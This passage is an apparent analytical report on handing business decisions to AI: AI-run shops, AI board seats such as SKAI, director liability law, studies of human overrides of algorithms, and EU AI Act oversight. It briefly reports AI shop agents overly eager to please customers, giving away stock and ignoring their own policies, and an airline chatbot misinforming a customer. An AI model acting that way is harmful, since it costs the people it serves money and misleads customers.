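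None of the agents had anything of its own to lose. Claudius's instructions warned it about bankruptcy, but it still gave away stock. Andon Labs protected the shop's workers by employing them itself, and wrote that nobody's livelihood there depended on an AI's judgement alone. An ordinary company that uses an agent to save money on managers would have less reason to pay people to guard against its mistakes.

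### Publicity, missing comparisons and older models

Critics doubt that these businesses are serious tests. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for Andon Market except to advertise Andon Labs, and admits that reporting on the shop helps do that. Andon Labs does have a commercial interest in publicity. Its recruitment page, Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*, describes its business as building "Safe Autonomous Organizations without humans in the loop", and in September 2026 the company announced that it was opening up the platform behind its experiments. Luna's blog post denied that the shop was a stunt, but Luna manages the shop and so is not a neutral source.

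Publicity can make the agents' results look better or worse. It raises sales by bringing in curious customers and sponsors for pastries. It also attracts pranksters, and people retell the story of the eggs far more often than they mention the electricity contract that Mona arranged without trouble. Andon Labs has published embarrassing details that an advertisement would leave out, but it presents itself as a safety specialist, so it can benefit from dramatic failures as well as successes. Specific facts, such as a bank balance or the number of late shifts, therefore deserve more trust than general claims about how autonomous the agents are. The same caution applies to Anthropic, which sells the model and wrote after Claudius's first, loss-making month that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon".

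A more serious weakness is that nobody gave a human manager the same lease, budget and instructions for comparison. Many new shops and cafés lose money, and the founders expected this one to, so the losses are weak evidence of how well it was managed. The individual errors are more informative, because few people would order eggs for a kitchen that can't cook them or forget a policy they had written. A proper trial would be fairly cheap with kiosks. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) already lists seven vending machines, six models and more than 500 users. People could run some of the machines and agents the others, swapping every month.

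The models are also dated. Claudius began on a model from early 2025, Luna was still using Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it recommended the dismissal, and much stronger models now exist. Project Vend's second phase gives some reason to expect these to do better, particularly at remembering policies and matching orders to equipment. They might still be too generous, since Anthropic attributes the excessive generosity to training that rewards helpfulness and thinks the agents ran the kiosk like a friend who wants to be nice. A more capable agent with the same inclination could calculate exactly what a discount would cost and still grant it.

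A stronger model might also detect sooner that a business is failing. The café has fewer than ten purchases on most days, so the most important decision left is whether to close it. Mona's known instructions were to run the café profitably, and did not include advising Andon Labs on whether to keep it open.

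## AI systems at the board table and the duties of directors

Andon Labs had to sign the lease and employ the staff for its AI shopkeeper because software cannot legally do either. Company boards face a similar limit. Since 2014, at least three organisations have announced that an AI system was joining their board. None of these systems has secure legal standing as a director, and no publicly known decision has depended on one.

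| System | Role the organisation announced | Legal standing |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL, at Deep Knowledge Ventures in Hong Kong (2014) | Board member with an equal vote on investments | Not a director; its human colleagues treated it as an observer |
| Aiden Insight, at IHC in Abu Dhabi (2024) | Observer without a vote | Observer |
| SKAI, at Samruk-Kazyna in Kazakhstan (2025) | Independent board member with a vote | In dispute; the financial regulator considers the appointment unlawful |

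### VITAL and Aiden Insight

Deep Knowledge Ventures, which invests in treatments for age-related diseases, licensed a program called VITAL from Aging Analytics, a British research agency. According to Finextra's *VC firm appoints algorithm to the board*, VITAL used machine learning to find financing trends in databases of life-science companies and predict which investments would succeed. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* counted VITAL as the sixth board member and quoted an employee who said the goal was partly to draw attention. MIT Technology Review called the seat "gimmicky". Florian Möslein, a German professor of company law, pointed out in *Robots in the Boardroom* (2018) that VITAL had no official status as a director under Hong Kong law.

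VITAL had already informed two investments before it got its board seat, so it did not need the seat to be useful. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the firm's managing partner, later went much further, claiming that VITAL saved the fund from collapse by steering it away from "overhyped projects", according to Appier's *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*. To check this, an outsider would need to know which projects the board rejected on VITAL's advice and what became of them.

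International Holding Company (IHC), the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, gave its AI system, Aiden Insight, a more modest role, which the Abu Dhabi Media Office described as "non-voting board observer". Fortune (2024) put IHC's value at $238 billion. IHC (2024) announced that the technology company G42 powered the system in collaboration with Microsoft. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chaired both IHC and the system's supplier, G42.

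Aiden attended its first meeting on 6 May 2024. IHC (2024) credited it with analysing decades of business data and helping the board make well-informed decisions, but this description does not distinguish its role from that of a good briefing paper. IHC (2025) reported that a second version followed a year later, with recommendations for limiting rising tax and finance costs. IHC does not appear to have named an investment that it made or dropped because of Aiden.

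### SKAI's vote

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, controls many of the country's largest oil, uranium, rail and electricity companies. Its assets are worth $96 billion, as Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, reports. In September 2025 the government, its only shareholder, elected SKAI to the board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes a neural network, based on the Kazakh language model Alem LLM, that analyses regulations, internal documents and the board's decisions since 2008. It can vote on strategic, financial and governance matters, according to Marabai (2025), in *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*

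SKAI first took part in a meeting in October 2025. Its main contribution recorded in the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) was a set of purchasing figures, which showed that the fund's companies had bought goods worth 721 billion tenge from domestic producers in nine months, 75 per cent more than a year earlier. The board then told management to support domestic producers more, as its chair, the prime minister, had already urged. The same account gives the previous year's figures as 414 contracts with 516 producers, which can hardly be right because there would be more producers than contracts. The error may be a typist's rather than SKAI's, but a director who relied on the comparison would have needed to notice it.

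The fund's chief executive at the time, Nurlan Zhakupov, said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at this meeting, as Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports. A single vote matters only when the others are evenly split. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* explains that the board decides by simple majority, and in October 2025 it had six human members. SKAI could therefore have decided an item only if they had split three against three. If each of them independently approved 90 per cent of proposals, the probability of such a split would be

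$$\binom{6}{3}\times 0.9^3\times 0.1^3 \approx 0.015.$$

The board considered 79 items in 2025, so an even split would happen about once a year. Even splits are probably rarer than that when directors talk to one another before voting. SKAI also sat on neither the audit committee nor the nomination and remuneration committee, where directors examine proposals before the full board votes.

The fund first told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, but has since changed its description. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it only as a member, alongside four human independent directors. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, from a 2026 draft share-listing document for the national railway company, calls it "an additional member on a pilot basis". The newer labels are more accurate, because an independent director should have no ties to management, and SKAI was trained on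 the fund's own files and runs on a supercomputer owned by one of the fund's companies. The fund still has large ambitions for AI. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* sets a target of up to 70 per cent of decisions "with AI support" within two years, but managers could meet it by asking AI for a summary before they decide.

On 11 November 2026 investigators detained Zhakupov and the head of the railway company on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. The allegation is unproven, and nothing public suggests that SKAI had information about any wrongdoing or could have detected it. But investigators can question a chief executive about his motives, and a court can punish him if he is guilty. Questioning or punishing SKAI would achieve little, so a person has to be responsible for its votes.

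### How boards use AI without giving it a seat

Far more boards use AI as an assistant. Birchall found in November 2026 that directors mostly used it to summarise board papers, tidy up minutes and answer questions. In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. At one company that makes frequent acquisitions, a director asks an AI to argue against every deal.

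Arguing against deals is probably the most useful of these tasks, because the AI complements the directors' work, like the boss in Orzach and Quist's model. It also spares directors from attacking a colleague's favourite project. But if the AI objects to every deal, the objection alone carries no information, so somebody has to judge each one on its merits.

Some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. If directors follow the AI whenever they are tied, it has the same influence as SKAI, whose vote could change the outcome only in a tie, but without a board seat. One chief executive half-jokingly told the head of Diligent, which makes software for boards, that he would be happy to replace a couple of his directors with AI. But part of a director's job is to supervise the chief executive, so if he chose and briefed the AI that replaced them, he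 would be choosing his own supervisor.

Board Intelligence, which builds AI software for boards, surveyed more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs. Birchall reports that 49 per cent of directors said their board was reviewing which decisions people should continue to make. This measures interest in delegation more than delegation itself, and people who answer such a survey may be keener on AI than most directors. Even Pippa Begg, the company's chief executive, called giving AI a formal vote "a dangerous leap". Mark Freebairn of the search firm Odgers knows of boards that have done it, but considers it very uncommon.

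Calling software a member of the team may make people less careful. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group gave 1,200 HR and finance managers identical documents to review, telling some that an AI tool had written them, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee had. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) reports that, at companies that already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, managers detected 16 per cent fewer errors when told the author was an "AI employee" rather than an "AI tool". Managers who reviewed ALEX-3's documents were also 44 per cent more likely to send the work to someone else for further review. The drop in detection comes from only part of the sample, and the study did not test directors. Still, a "digital board member" invites the same mistake, because each director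 may assume that it is accountable for its own figures.

### An executive committee of nine agents

For a 2026 experiment, an international team from a community called RepresentAI designed a simulation in which AI agents fill all nine seats on a listed company's executive committee during a regulatory crisis. MuyPymes' *El experimento que mide qué puede delegar en la IA* (2026) describes it as a test of whether an agent can replace an executive.

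A committee of nine agents may not provide nine independent opinions. If nine members are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 90 per cent of the time. If all nine run on the same model and make the same mistakes, the committee will be right only 70 per cent of the time, whatever titles its members have. Claudius and its AI boss, which shared a model, were closer to the second case. A committee of agents could also reach agreement faster than a human committee because none of them has a department to defend, but it would be worse at exposing conflicts.

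To learn what executives could safely delegate, researchers would have to give a human committee the same crisis and papers as the AI committee. Experts could then score both committees' decisions without knowing which committee had made them. Their scores would still be opinions, as in the Aristotle trial, unless the simulation also modelled what the regulator, customers and investors did next.

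### What Delaware law requires of directors

Many of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. A Delaware board could let SKAI speak at meetings but could not count its vote.

The same law puts a company's affairs under the management or direction of its board. The word "direction" gives boards a lot of room to delegate. In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), Delaware's Supreme Court treated an informed decision to delegate as a business judgement like any other, but held that directors may not give up their basic duty to direct the company. A board can almost certainly let an AI reset prices within limits the board has set, but it would probably be giving up its duty if it bound itself in advance to buy whichever companies an AI chose.

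Directors cannot check everything themselves, so the law protects them when they rely in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers and employees. They may also rely on outside experts if they reasonably believe the subject is within the expert's competence and if the company selected the expert with reasonable care.

The business judgment rule protects the decision itself. Courts presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. Gross negligence in gathering information overturns this presumption, but a large loss does not. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved its sale at a two-hour meeting after a 20-minute oral presentation, without reading the merger agreement or seeing a valuation of the company. The court found them grossly negligent because of how they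 had reached the decision, even though the price was well above the market price of the shares.

Directors also have a duty of oversight between decisions. Under *In re Caremark* (1996) and *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), they are liable if they made no attempt to set up a system for reporting problems, or set one up and consciously ignored it. Shareholders have to prove bad faith, so they rarely win. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the court allowed a claim to proceed against directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose contaminated products killed three people. Its board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety. Directors of a lender whose AI approves every loan could face a similar claim if they never ask how they would learn of its errors.

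After *Van Gorkom*, Delaware allowed companies to add a clause to their charters that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies have adopted one, so shareholders who show that directors were careless often cannot recover any money from them.

### Kazakhstan and the validity of decisions

Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies also limits board membership to natural persons. The fund responds that a special law on the sovereign wealth fund lets its sole shareholder elect the board. Ospanov (2025) argues in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that this settles who elects the directors but not who is eligible. The general company law still applies wherever the special law makes no rule of its own.

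Delaware law usually focuses on whether directors acted carefully and honestly, and it gives companies and courts ways to ratify a decision with a procedural defect. Ospanov worries that SKAI's presence could expose the fund's decisions themselves to challenge. Kazakh law lets a shareholder challenge in court a board decision that broke the procedural rules and harmed the shareholder's or the company's interests. A director who was absent or voted against the decision can also sue.

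Kazakh law also forbids directors to delegate their functions to others. The fund's board held 16 of its 21 meetings in 2025 by absentee ballot. Someone presumably has to fill in SKAI's ballot, and a court could regard that as delegation. Ospanov therefore advises investors who do business with the fund to obtain written promises of compensation in case a court invalidates a decision. The risk seems small while the fund's only shareholder is the government that appointed SKAI, but a bond may still be outstanding after the government has lost interest in the pilot project.

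Kazakhstan's Astana International Financial Centre, a zone with its own commercial law, lets companies serve as directors. A company could take a board seat there and have an AI make its decisions. Other shareholders would at least have a legal person to sue, although that company might have no money.

### An acquisition that nobody examined

Suppose the coffee-machine maker were a Delaware company and its AI recommended buying a Brazilian rival for $200 million. The finance chief forwards the recommendation and the board approves it in ten minutes. Nobody checks the AI's statement that the rival owns its main factory. The rival actually rents it, and the lease ends in a year. The company later writes off $120 million, and shareholders sue the directors on its behalf.

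The shareholders would compare the case to *Van Gorkom*. The directors committed $200 million without reading the contracts or questioning anyone who had. A legal review might have cost $500,000, and would have been worth it even with a 1-in-240 chance of preventing the loss. The shareholders would add that reliance on an adviser is no defence if nobody had reason to think the adviser competent. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), Delaware's Supreme Court accepted that even a board advised by an expert can be grossly negligent if it overlooks an obvious, important and easily available fact.

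The directors would reply that courts should not judge a decision by its result, and that they had relied on the finance chief, as the law allows. The reliance argument is stronger if he presented the analysis as his own than if he only passed on the AI's report. It also depends on what the directors knew.

| What the directors did | Did they breach their duty of care? | Would they pay damages if the charter excuses carelessness? |
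|---|---|---|
| Reasonably believed that the finance chief had checked the report | Probably not | No |
| Never asked whether anyone had checked it | Quite possibly | Probably not |
| Knew that nobody had checked it and approved the deal anyway | Very probably | Possibly, because conscious indifference can count as bad faith |
| Had competent lawyers check the contracts, but the lawyers missed the lease | No | No |

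These outcomes are predictions from general principles, since Delaware's courts do not appear to have decided such a case. They give directors an awkward incentive not to ask whether anyone checked, because a director who asks, hears that nobody did and votes yes is less safe than one who never asks. The finance chief may be more exposed than the board. Since 2022, Delaware charters have been able to excuse carelessness by some officers as well as by directors, but the protection for officers does not cover suits on the company's behalf.

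### Whether software counts as an expert

The directors would be in a stronger position if the AI counted as an expert. Delaware law protects directors who rely on a "person" with professional or expert competence, and its general definition of a person includes companies but does not mention software. The vendor is a company, but it has probably never seen the deal, and its terms of use may disclaim responsibility for the advice. A defence lawyer could argue instead that the AI's report is one of the records of the directors' company, but that seems strained because a recommendation to spend $200 million is unlike a record of last month's sales.

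There is a reasonable argument for extending the protection to software. The rule exists to encourage boards to draw on knowledge they lack, and a well-tested system may provide better information about Brazilian coffee machines than a junior banker does. But the board would still need evidence that the system was good at the task in question, and new evidence whenever the vendor changed the model. For acquisitions there is little such evidence, since the model that Qu and colleagues tested did barely better than always forecasting a rise.

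### Whether ignoring good AI could become a breach

Delaware expects directors to consider the important information reasonably available to them, and an AI analysis that costs a few dollars is easily available. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a classic American negligence case, two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. The court held the tugs' owner responsible, even though most tug companies did not supply radios at the time. By similar reasoning, if AI becomes as reliable a source of warnings, a board could be at fault for not using it, even when other boards don't use it.

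That case concerned ordinary negligence, though, while directors in Delaware are protected unless they are grossly negligent. They may also disagree with any adviser if they have a reason. The kind of warning they ignore matters more. When the model of Qu and colleagues predicted that a buyer's shares would fall, it was wrong about half the time, so a board could sensibly go ahead despite that warning. But if an AI warns that the factory's lease ends in a year, a lawyer can check within an hour, and directors who did not ask one to would struggle to defend themselves. A board that asks an AI to argue against every deal will collect many written warnings, and shareholders' lawyers may later be able to read them.

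### The company's liability to outsiders

An outsider who relies on what a company's software tells him can bring a claim against the company without proving anything about its directors. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

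In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay a customer, Jake Moffatt, about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada had denied liability for what its chatbot told him. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

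The decision does not bind other courts, and judges have less sympathy for a business buying a rival than for a bereaved passenger. If an AI agent negotiating the Brazilian purchase promised the seller that all the workers would keep their jobs, the final contract could exclude that promise. Distributors, suppliers and job applicants often have no such contract, and a company that lets an agent deal with them should expect to be held responsible for what the agent tells them.

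If the company has to pay, it can recover the money from its directors only by proving a breach that the charter does not excuse, so shareholders bear most of the cost of an AI's mistakes. The legal specialists whom Aghion and Tirole cited in 1997 wanted liability to fall on whoever has real authority, but an AI has no money to pay damages. Delaware law holds the people with formal authority responsible but lets companies excuse most of their carelessness. A company that wants someone to have a personal stake in the AI's decisions has to arrange it by contract, for example by naming an executive responsible for each system and making part of her bonus repayable.

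## When people may overrule the machine

An executive who is accountable for an AI system will want the right to override it, or replace its decision with her own. Whether the firm gains depends on how well she uses that right. Studies of older software found that people overrode it too often, although some of their overrides were very profitable.

### Two field studies of override

An American car-parts retailer had a tool that flagged poorly selling products for removal from particular stores. Its merchants, who decide what each store stocks, rejected more than half of the tool's recommendations. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested whether the merchants were right. For each product, the company ignored the overrides in a random 15 per cent of stores and followed them in the rest. The trial lasted 12 months and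 covered more than 30,000 products.

*In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (George Mason University, 2021) reports that when merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode the tool's decisions, they reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent overall but raised it by more than 23 per cent for new products. The tool relied heavily on past sales, and new parts have almost none. Drivers take new cars to dealers while the warranty lasts, so a retailer sees little of the early demand. The merchants learned of this demand from the manufacturers, who also supply the dealers. The overrides reduced profitability overall because most of the parts were for older cars, where the merchants had no such advantage.

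The trial tested only overrides that kept a product the tool would have dropped. The merchants may have been reluctant to drop products they had chosen, and might have done better at spotting products that the tool wrongly kept.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruit for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but let managers hire whomever they preferred. After a firm adopted the test, new workers stayed about 25 per cent longer. Longer stays mattered because the typical worker left after 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training.

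Hoffman and colleagues then compared managers who often overrode the test with those who rarely did. For each person hired, they counted one exception for every applicant with a better rating whom the manager passed over. The exception rate was the total divided by the largest number possible. If three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs, a manager who hires one of each has passed over two greens for the yellow, which makes two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so her exception rate is a third. The average rate was 22 per cent.

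Workers left 6 to 7 per cent sooner if their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. Exceptions did not appear to raise output per hour either, although only some of the firms measured it. The study was not a randomised trial, and its data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned her down could appear to have ignored the test. But the result held in cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. To check whether managers made exceptions because they knew something the test had missed, the researchers looked at people whom a manager had passed over for a red applicant but hired in a later month. The greens among them stayed about 14 per cent longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and the yellows about 12 per cent longer.

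Both studies predate LLMs and concern operational choices that firms make thousands of times and whose results they can measure within months. An LLM could also make some overrides unnecessary. A merchant who hears that a new part is selling well could tell the system, which could then revise its forecast.

### Separating good overrides from bad ones

At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, an algorithm sets most prices, but managers who specialise in one kind of clothing can override it with lower ones. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two field experiments there. In the first, with 32,000 products in 12 countries, the company blocked some of the overrides that it expected to do badly, and its profits on those products rose. In the second, with 650,000 products in eight countries, it blocked overrides whatever their expected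 quality. Revenue fell, but profit did not change significantly, because the good overrides had been offsetting the bad ones.

Zalando predicted an override's quality by comparing the profit margins it expected at the manager's price and at the algorithm's. This method may have worked because many bad overrides came from managers setting one discount for every country, while the algorithm could adjust to local demand. It could also block managers who knew something that the forecasts had missed. The coffee-machine maker could use a similar filter for weekly prices in Brazil, but it has no forecast of the whole venture good enough to use in deciding which of its directors' objections should count.

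### Algorithm aversion and automation bias

People tend to rely too little on software after they have seen it make a mistake, even if it is more accurate than they are. Berkeley Dietvorst and co-authors documented this in 2015 and called it algorithm aversion. Suppose a program misjudges 10 applicants in 100 and a manager misjudges 20. If she abandons the program after its third mistake because she expected it to be perfect, she will make twice as many mistakes from then on as the program would have.

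The right to override can make people more willing to use software. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had participants play firms that competed on price and could delegate pricing to a self-learning algorithm. Participants delegated more when they could override the algorithm's prices. A firm may therefore accept some bad overrides so that its managers will use a good system.

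Automation bias, the opposite error, looks like efficiency until someone finds the mistakes. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) discusses an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 for a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities. They worked faster than consultants without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Lijo points out that they may have trusted the model too much, or seen little reason to check its work because a mistake in an experiment had no consequences for them.

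The same manager can trust an AI agent too much and later too little. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* cites research on both errors, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that people can quickly withdraw their trust after an unexpected failure. A manager might stop checking after a year of sound recommendations, miss a serious mistake, and then reject good advice for the next year.

### What review of AI output costs and catches

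Careful review uses up much of the time AI saves. In 2025 OpenAI said that leading models could do the professional tasks in its GDPval test roughly 100 times faster than experts. But Lijo reports that the work goes only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster when an expert reviews every output from GPT-5 and redoes the failures, so a seven-hour task still takes at least five hours. Even if GPT-5 never failed, review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times.

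Reviewers also miss a lot. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials with journal reviewers. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68 per cent did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine major errors, and short training courses helped only modestly. The trials suggest that an expert's signature on an AI's report is weak evidence that the report is right, although they tested reviewers only on papers written by people.

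Review works better when the evidence is easy to find. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the legal requirements for a ruling against someone who had not responded to the claim. An AI assistant that provided citations raised their accuracy by 6 per cent and cut their review time by over 25 per cent. They were reviewing court files rather than an AI's decision, but an agent's report on Brazil could cite contracts and sales figures in the same way.

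Lijo tested how a reviewer behaves when it is misinformed about how often the drafter makes mistakes. The reviewer, itself an AI model, checked AI-written briefs with nine figures each against company filings. When told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment did not test people, but a vendor's exaggerated accuracy claim could plausibly make them careless too.

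### When review pays

Suppose a machine's decisions are wrong with probability $q$. A reviewer catches a share $s$ of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses a share $f$ of the right ones. Each wrong decision costs the firm $L$, whoever made it, and each review costs $v$. Review pays if

$$\big[qs-(1-q)f\big]L > v.$$

The first term in the brackets is the chance that the reviewer removes an error, and the second is the chance that she adds one. If review cost nothing, it would still pay only when

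$$q > \frac{f}{s+f}.$$

A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors and reverses 5 per cent of good decisions therefore does more harm than good if the machine errs less than about 7.7 per cent of the time. If she catches a third of errors, as the journal reviewers did, she helps only if the machine errs more than 13 per cent of the time.

The table applies the formula to two decisions at the coffee-machine maker, with invented numbers.

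| Decision | $q$ | $s$ | $f$ | $L$ | $v$ | Expected gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly price | 10% | 60% | 5% | $2,000 | $50 | −$20 |
| Weekly price, better AI | 2% | 60% | 5% | $2,000 | $50 | −$124 |
| Plant in Brazil | 10% | 60% | 5% | $20 million | $200,000 | +$100,000 |
| Plant, sharper reviewer | 10% | 80% | 5% | $20 million | $200,000 | +$500,000 |
| Plant, more suspicious reviewer | 10% | 60% | 7% | $20 million | $200,000 | −$260,000 |

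High stakes justify expensive review only if the reviewer improves the decision. In the last row, the reviewer misjudges just two more good decisions in every hundred, which turns a gain of $100,000 into a loss.

Lijo models how much a reviewer should check an AI's work. In his example, it takes five minutes on average to find an existing error, ten minutes to repair it and 600 minutes to deal with one that gets through. Checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 0.85 per cent. Above that rate, a reviewer who knows how often the AI errs responds to a better AI by checking less, so she lets an error through in about 0.85 per cent of tasks however good the AI is. To reduce these errors, the firm would have to make checking easier or make her bear more of the consequences of a mistake.

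Lijo also concludes that trusting the AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. A worker who thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra errors come back. If she thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is, she loses only about seven minutes. However, he assumes that reviewers never replace a correct answer with a wrong one. That is reasonable for figures they can look up, but the merchants and hiring managers often replaced a good decision with a worse one.

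### Why strategic decisions supply too little data

A firm that sets prices every week can measure $q$, $s$ and $f$ within a year or two. For decisions like the one about the plant, it may never learn any of them. To be 95 per cent confident that an AI errs less than 7.7 per cent of the time, it would need 38 decisions in a row without an error. At one decision a year, that would take until the 2060s, and the vendor will have replaced the model many times by then. Lijo's threshold of 0.85 per cent would require 352 checks in a row without an error.

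The share of errors caught is even harder to estimate, because only the wrong decisions provide evidence about it. Thirty decisions with an error rate of 10 per cent contain about three errors. If the reviewer caught two of them, her true success rate could be anywhere from 9 to 99 per cent. To find out how often she reverses good decisions, the firm would have to know how those decisions would have turned out. The car-parts retailer could compare stores that follow its merchants with stores that follow its tool, but the coffee-machine maker can't make such a comparison, because it either builds its plant or doesn't.

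The firm could partly remedy this by planting errors in some of the AI's reports, as researchers have done with manuscripts sent to journal reviewers, and counting how many its directors notice. It could also score the smaller forecasts inside each plan, such as the date of a permit or the first quarter's sales. The firm would then learn whether its directors notice a false statement about a lease and whether the AI predicts permits well, but it would learn much less about whether either can judge if the firm should operate in Brazil.

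### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override AI systems in uses it classifies as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that their overseers can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. A person does not have to approve every decision, and only some biometric identifications need separate confirmation by at least two people.

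The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law firm Taylor Wessing adds that these companies must monitor the system, and must suspend it and inform the authorities if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

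Annex III lists uses that can seriously affect people's lives. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, gives employment screening, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure as examples. The list does not include entering a market, buying a rival or pricing a coffee machine, so most corporate strategy falls outside these rules, however much money is at stake. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that classification depends on what a system is for and how a company actually uses it. An LLM that recommends closing the German factory is probably not high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if the company uses it to choose which workers to dismiss. The credit rule covers loans to people, not to companies. The agent that hired baristas for the Stockholm café would probably fall under the employment rule if it hired them after December 2027.

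*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers, because automation bias also depends on how and where people use a system. A provider can warn about over-reliance but can't stop an employer from giving one recruiter 500 applications a day. The analysis also predicts that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

The Act will guarantee the right to override in hiring, where Hoffman and colleagues found that managers used it badly. But they measured how long workers stayed, while the Act aims to protect applicants' health, safety and rights. A test that predicts tenure well could still discriminate against disabled people, for example, and somebody needs the power to overrule it. The manager who does so may also be prejudiced, so an employer should record who overrides the system and for which applicants.

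### Rules for widening or narrowing an AI's authority

Most firms will want to review some of an agent's decisions, but not all. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) distinguishes an agent's authority (which decisions it may make) from its autonomy (how independently it makes them). In the paper's simulation of a beer supply chain, more autonomy helped the companies nearer the brewery and harmed those nearer the customer, so one setting is unlikely to suit a whole firm. The table compares four ways to set limits on an agent.

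| Rule | Example in Brazil | What the firm has to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval threshold | A person signs every contract above $50,000 | What is at stake, and how good its reviewers are | Approval causes delays, and a large contract can be split into small ones |
| Spending cap | The AI may have no more than $500,000 committed at any time | How much it can afford to lose | It limits the damage but does not improve the decisions |
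| Reversibility rule | The AI may change prices but not sign leases | What it would cost to undo each action | Many small steps can add up to a large commitment |
| Authority based on a record | The AI's sales forecast gets more weight as it proves accurate | How accurate the AI has been | It needs many scored decisions |

The formula for review gives a rough approval threshold. With the numbers in the first row of the earlier table, a $50 review is worth its cost when a decision has more than about $3,300 at stake. If the AI's error rate falls from 10 to 8 per cent, the threshold rises to $25,000. A firm that never raises its threshold as its AI improves will waste a lot of its managers' time.

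Delay is another drawback of requiring human approval. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 government buyers in Pakistan that moved authority from the officials who monitored purchases to the buyers. Prices fell by 9 per cent with no loss of quality, and the effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Part of the gain may have come from the buyers' greater motivation, which an AI doesn't need, but a slow approver would delay an AI's purchases just as much.

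Approval can also mean little when people must approve many decisions at once. At Zalando, a second group of managers approves the proposed discounts in batches that can contain thousands of products, and checks only whether the overall discount fits the country's budget. The company relies more on automatic limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next. It can set such limits without estimating how often the algorithm is wrong. A cap on unsold houses would have restrained Zillow in the same way, if its executives had not raised it.

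*Intelligent AI Delegation* recommends tighter control over actions that are hard to undo, such as making a financial trade, deleting a database or sending an email to an outsider, than over reversible ones, such as drafting the email. This rule suits strategic decisions well, because being hard to reverse is part of what makes them strategic. But the firm has to apply it to the whole course of action. An agent that is free to advertise, recruit dealers and promise delivery dates could leave the board with little choice about the plant, even though no single step looked irreversible.

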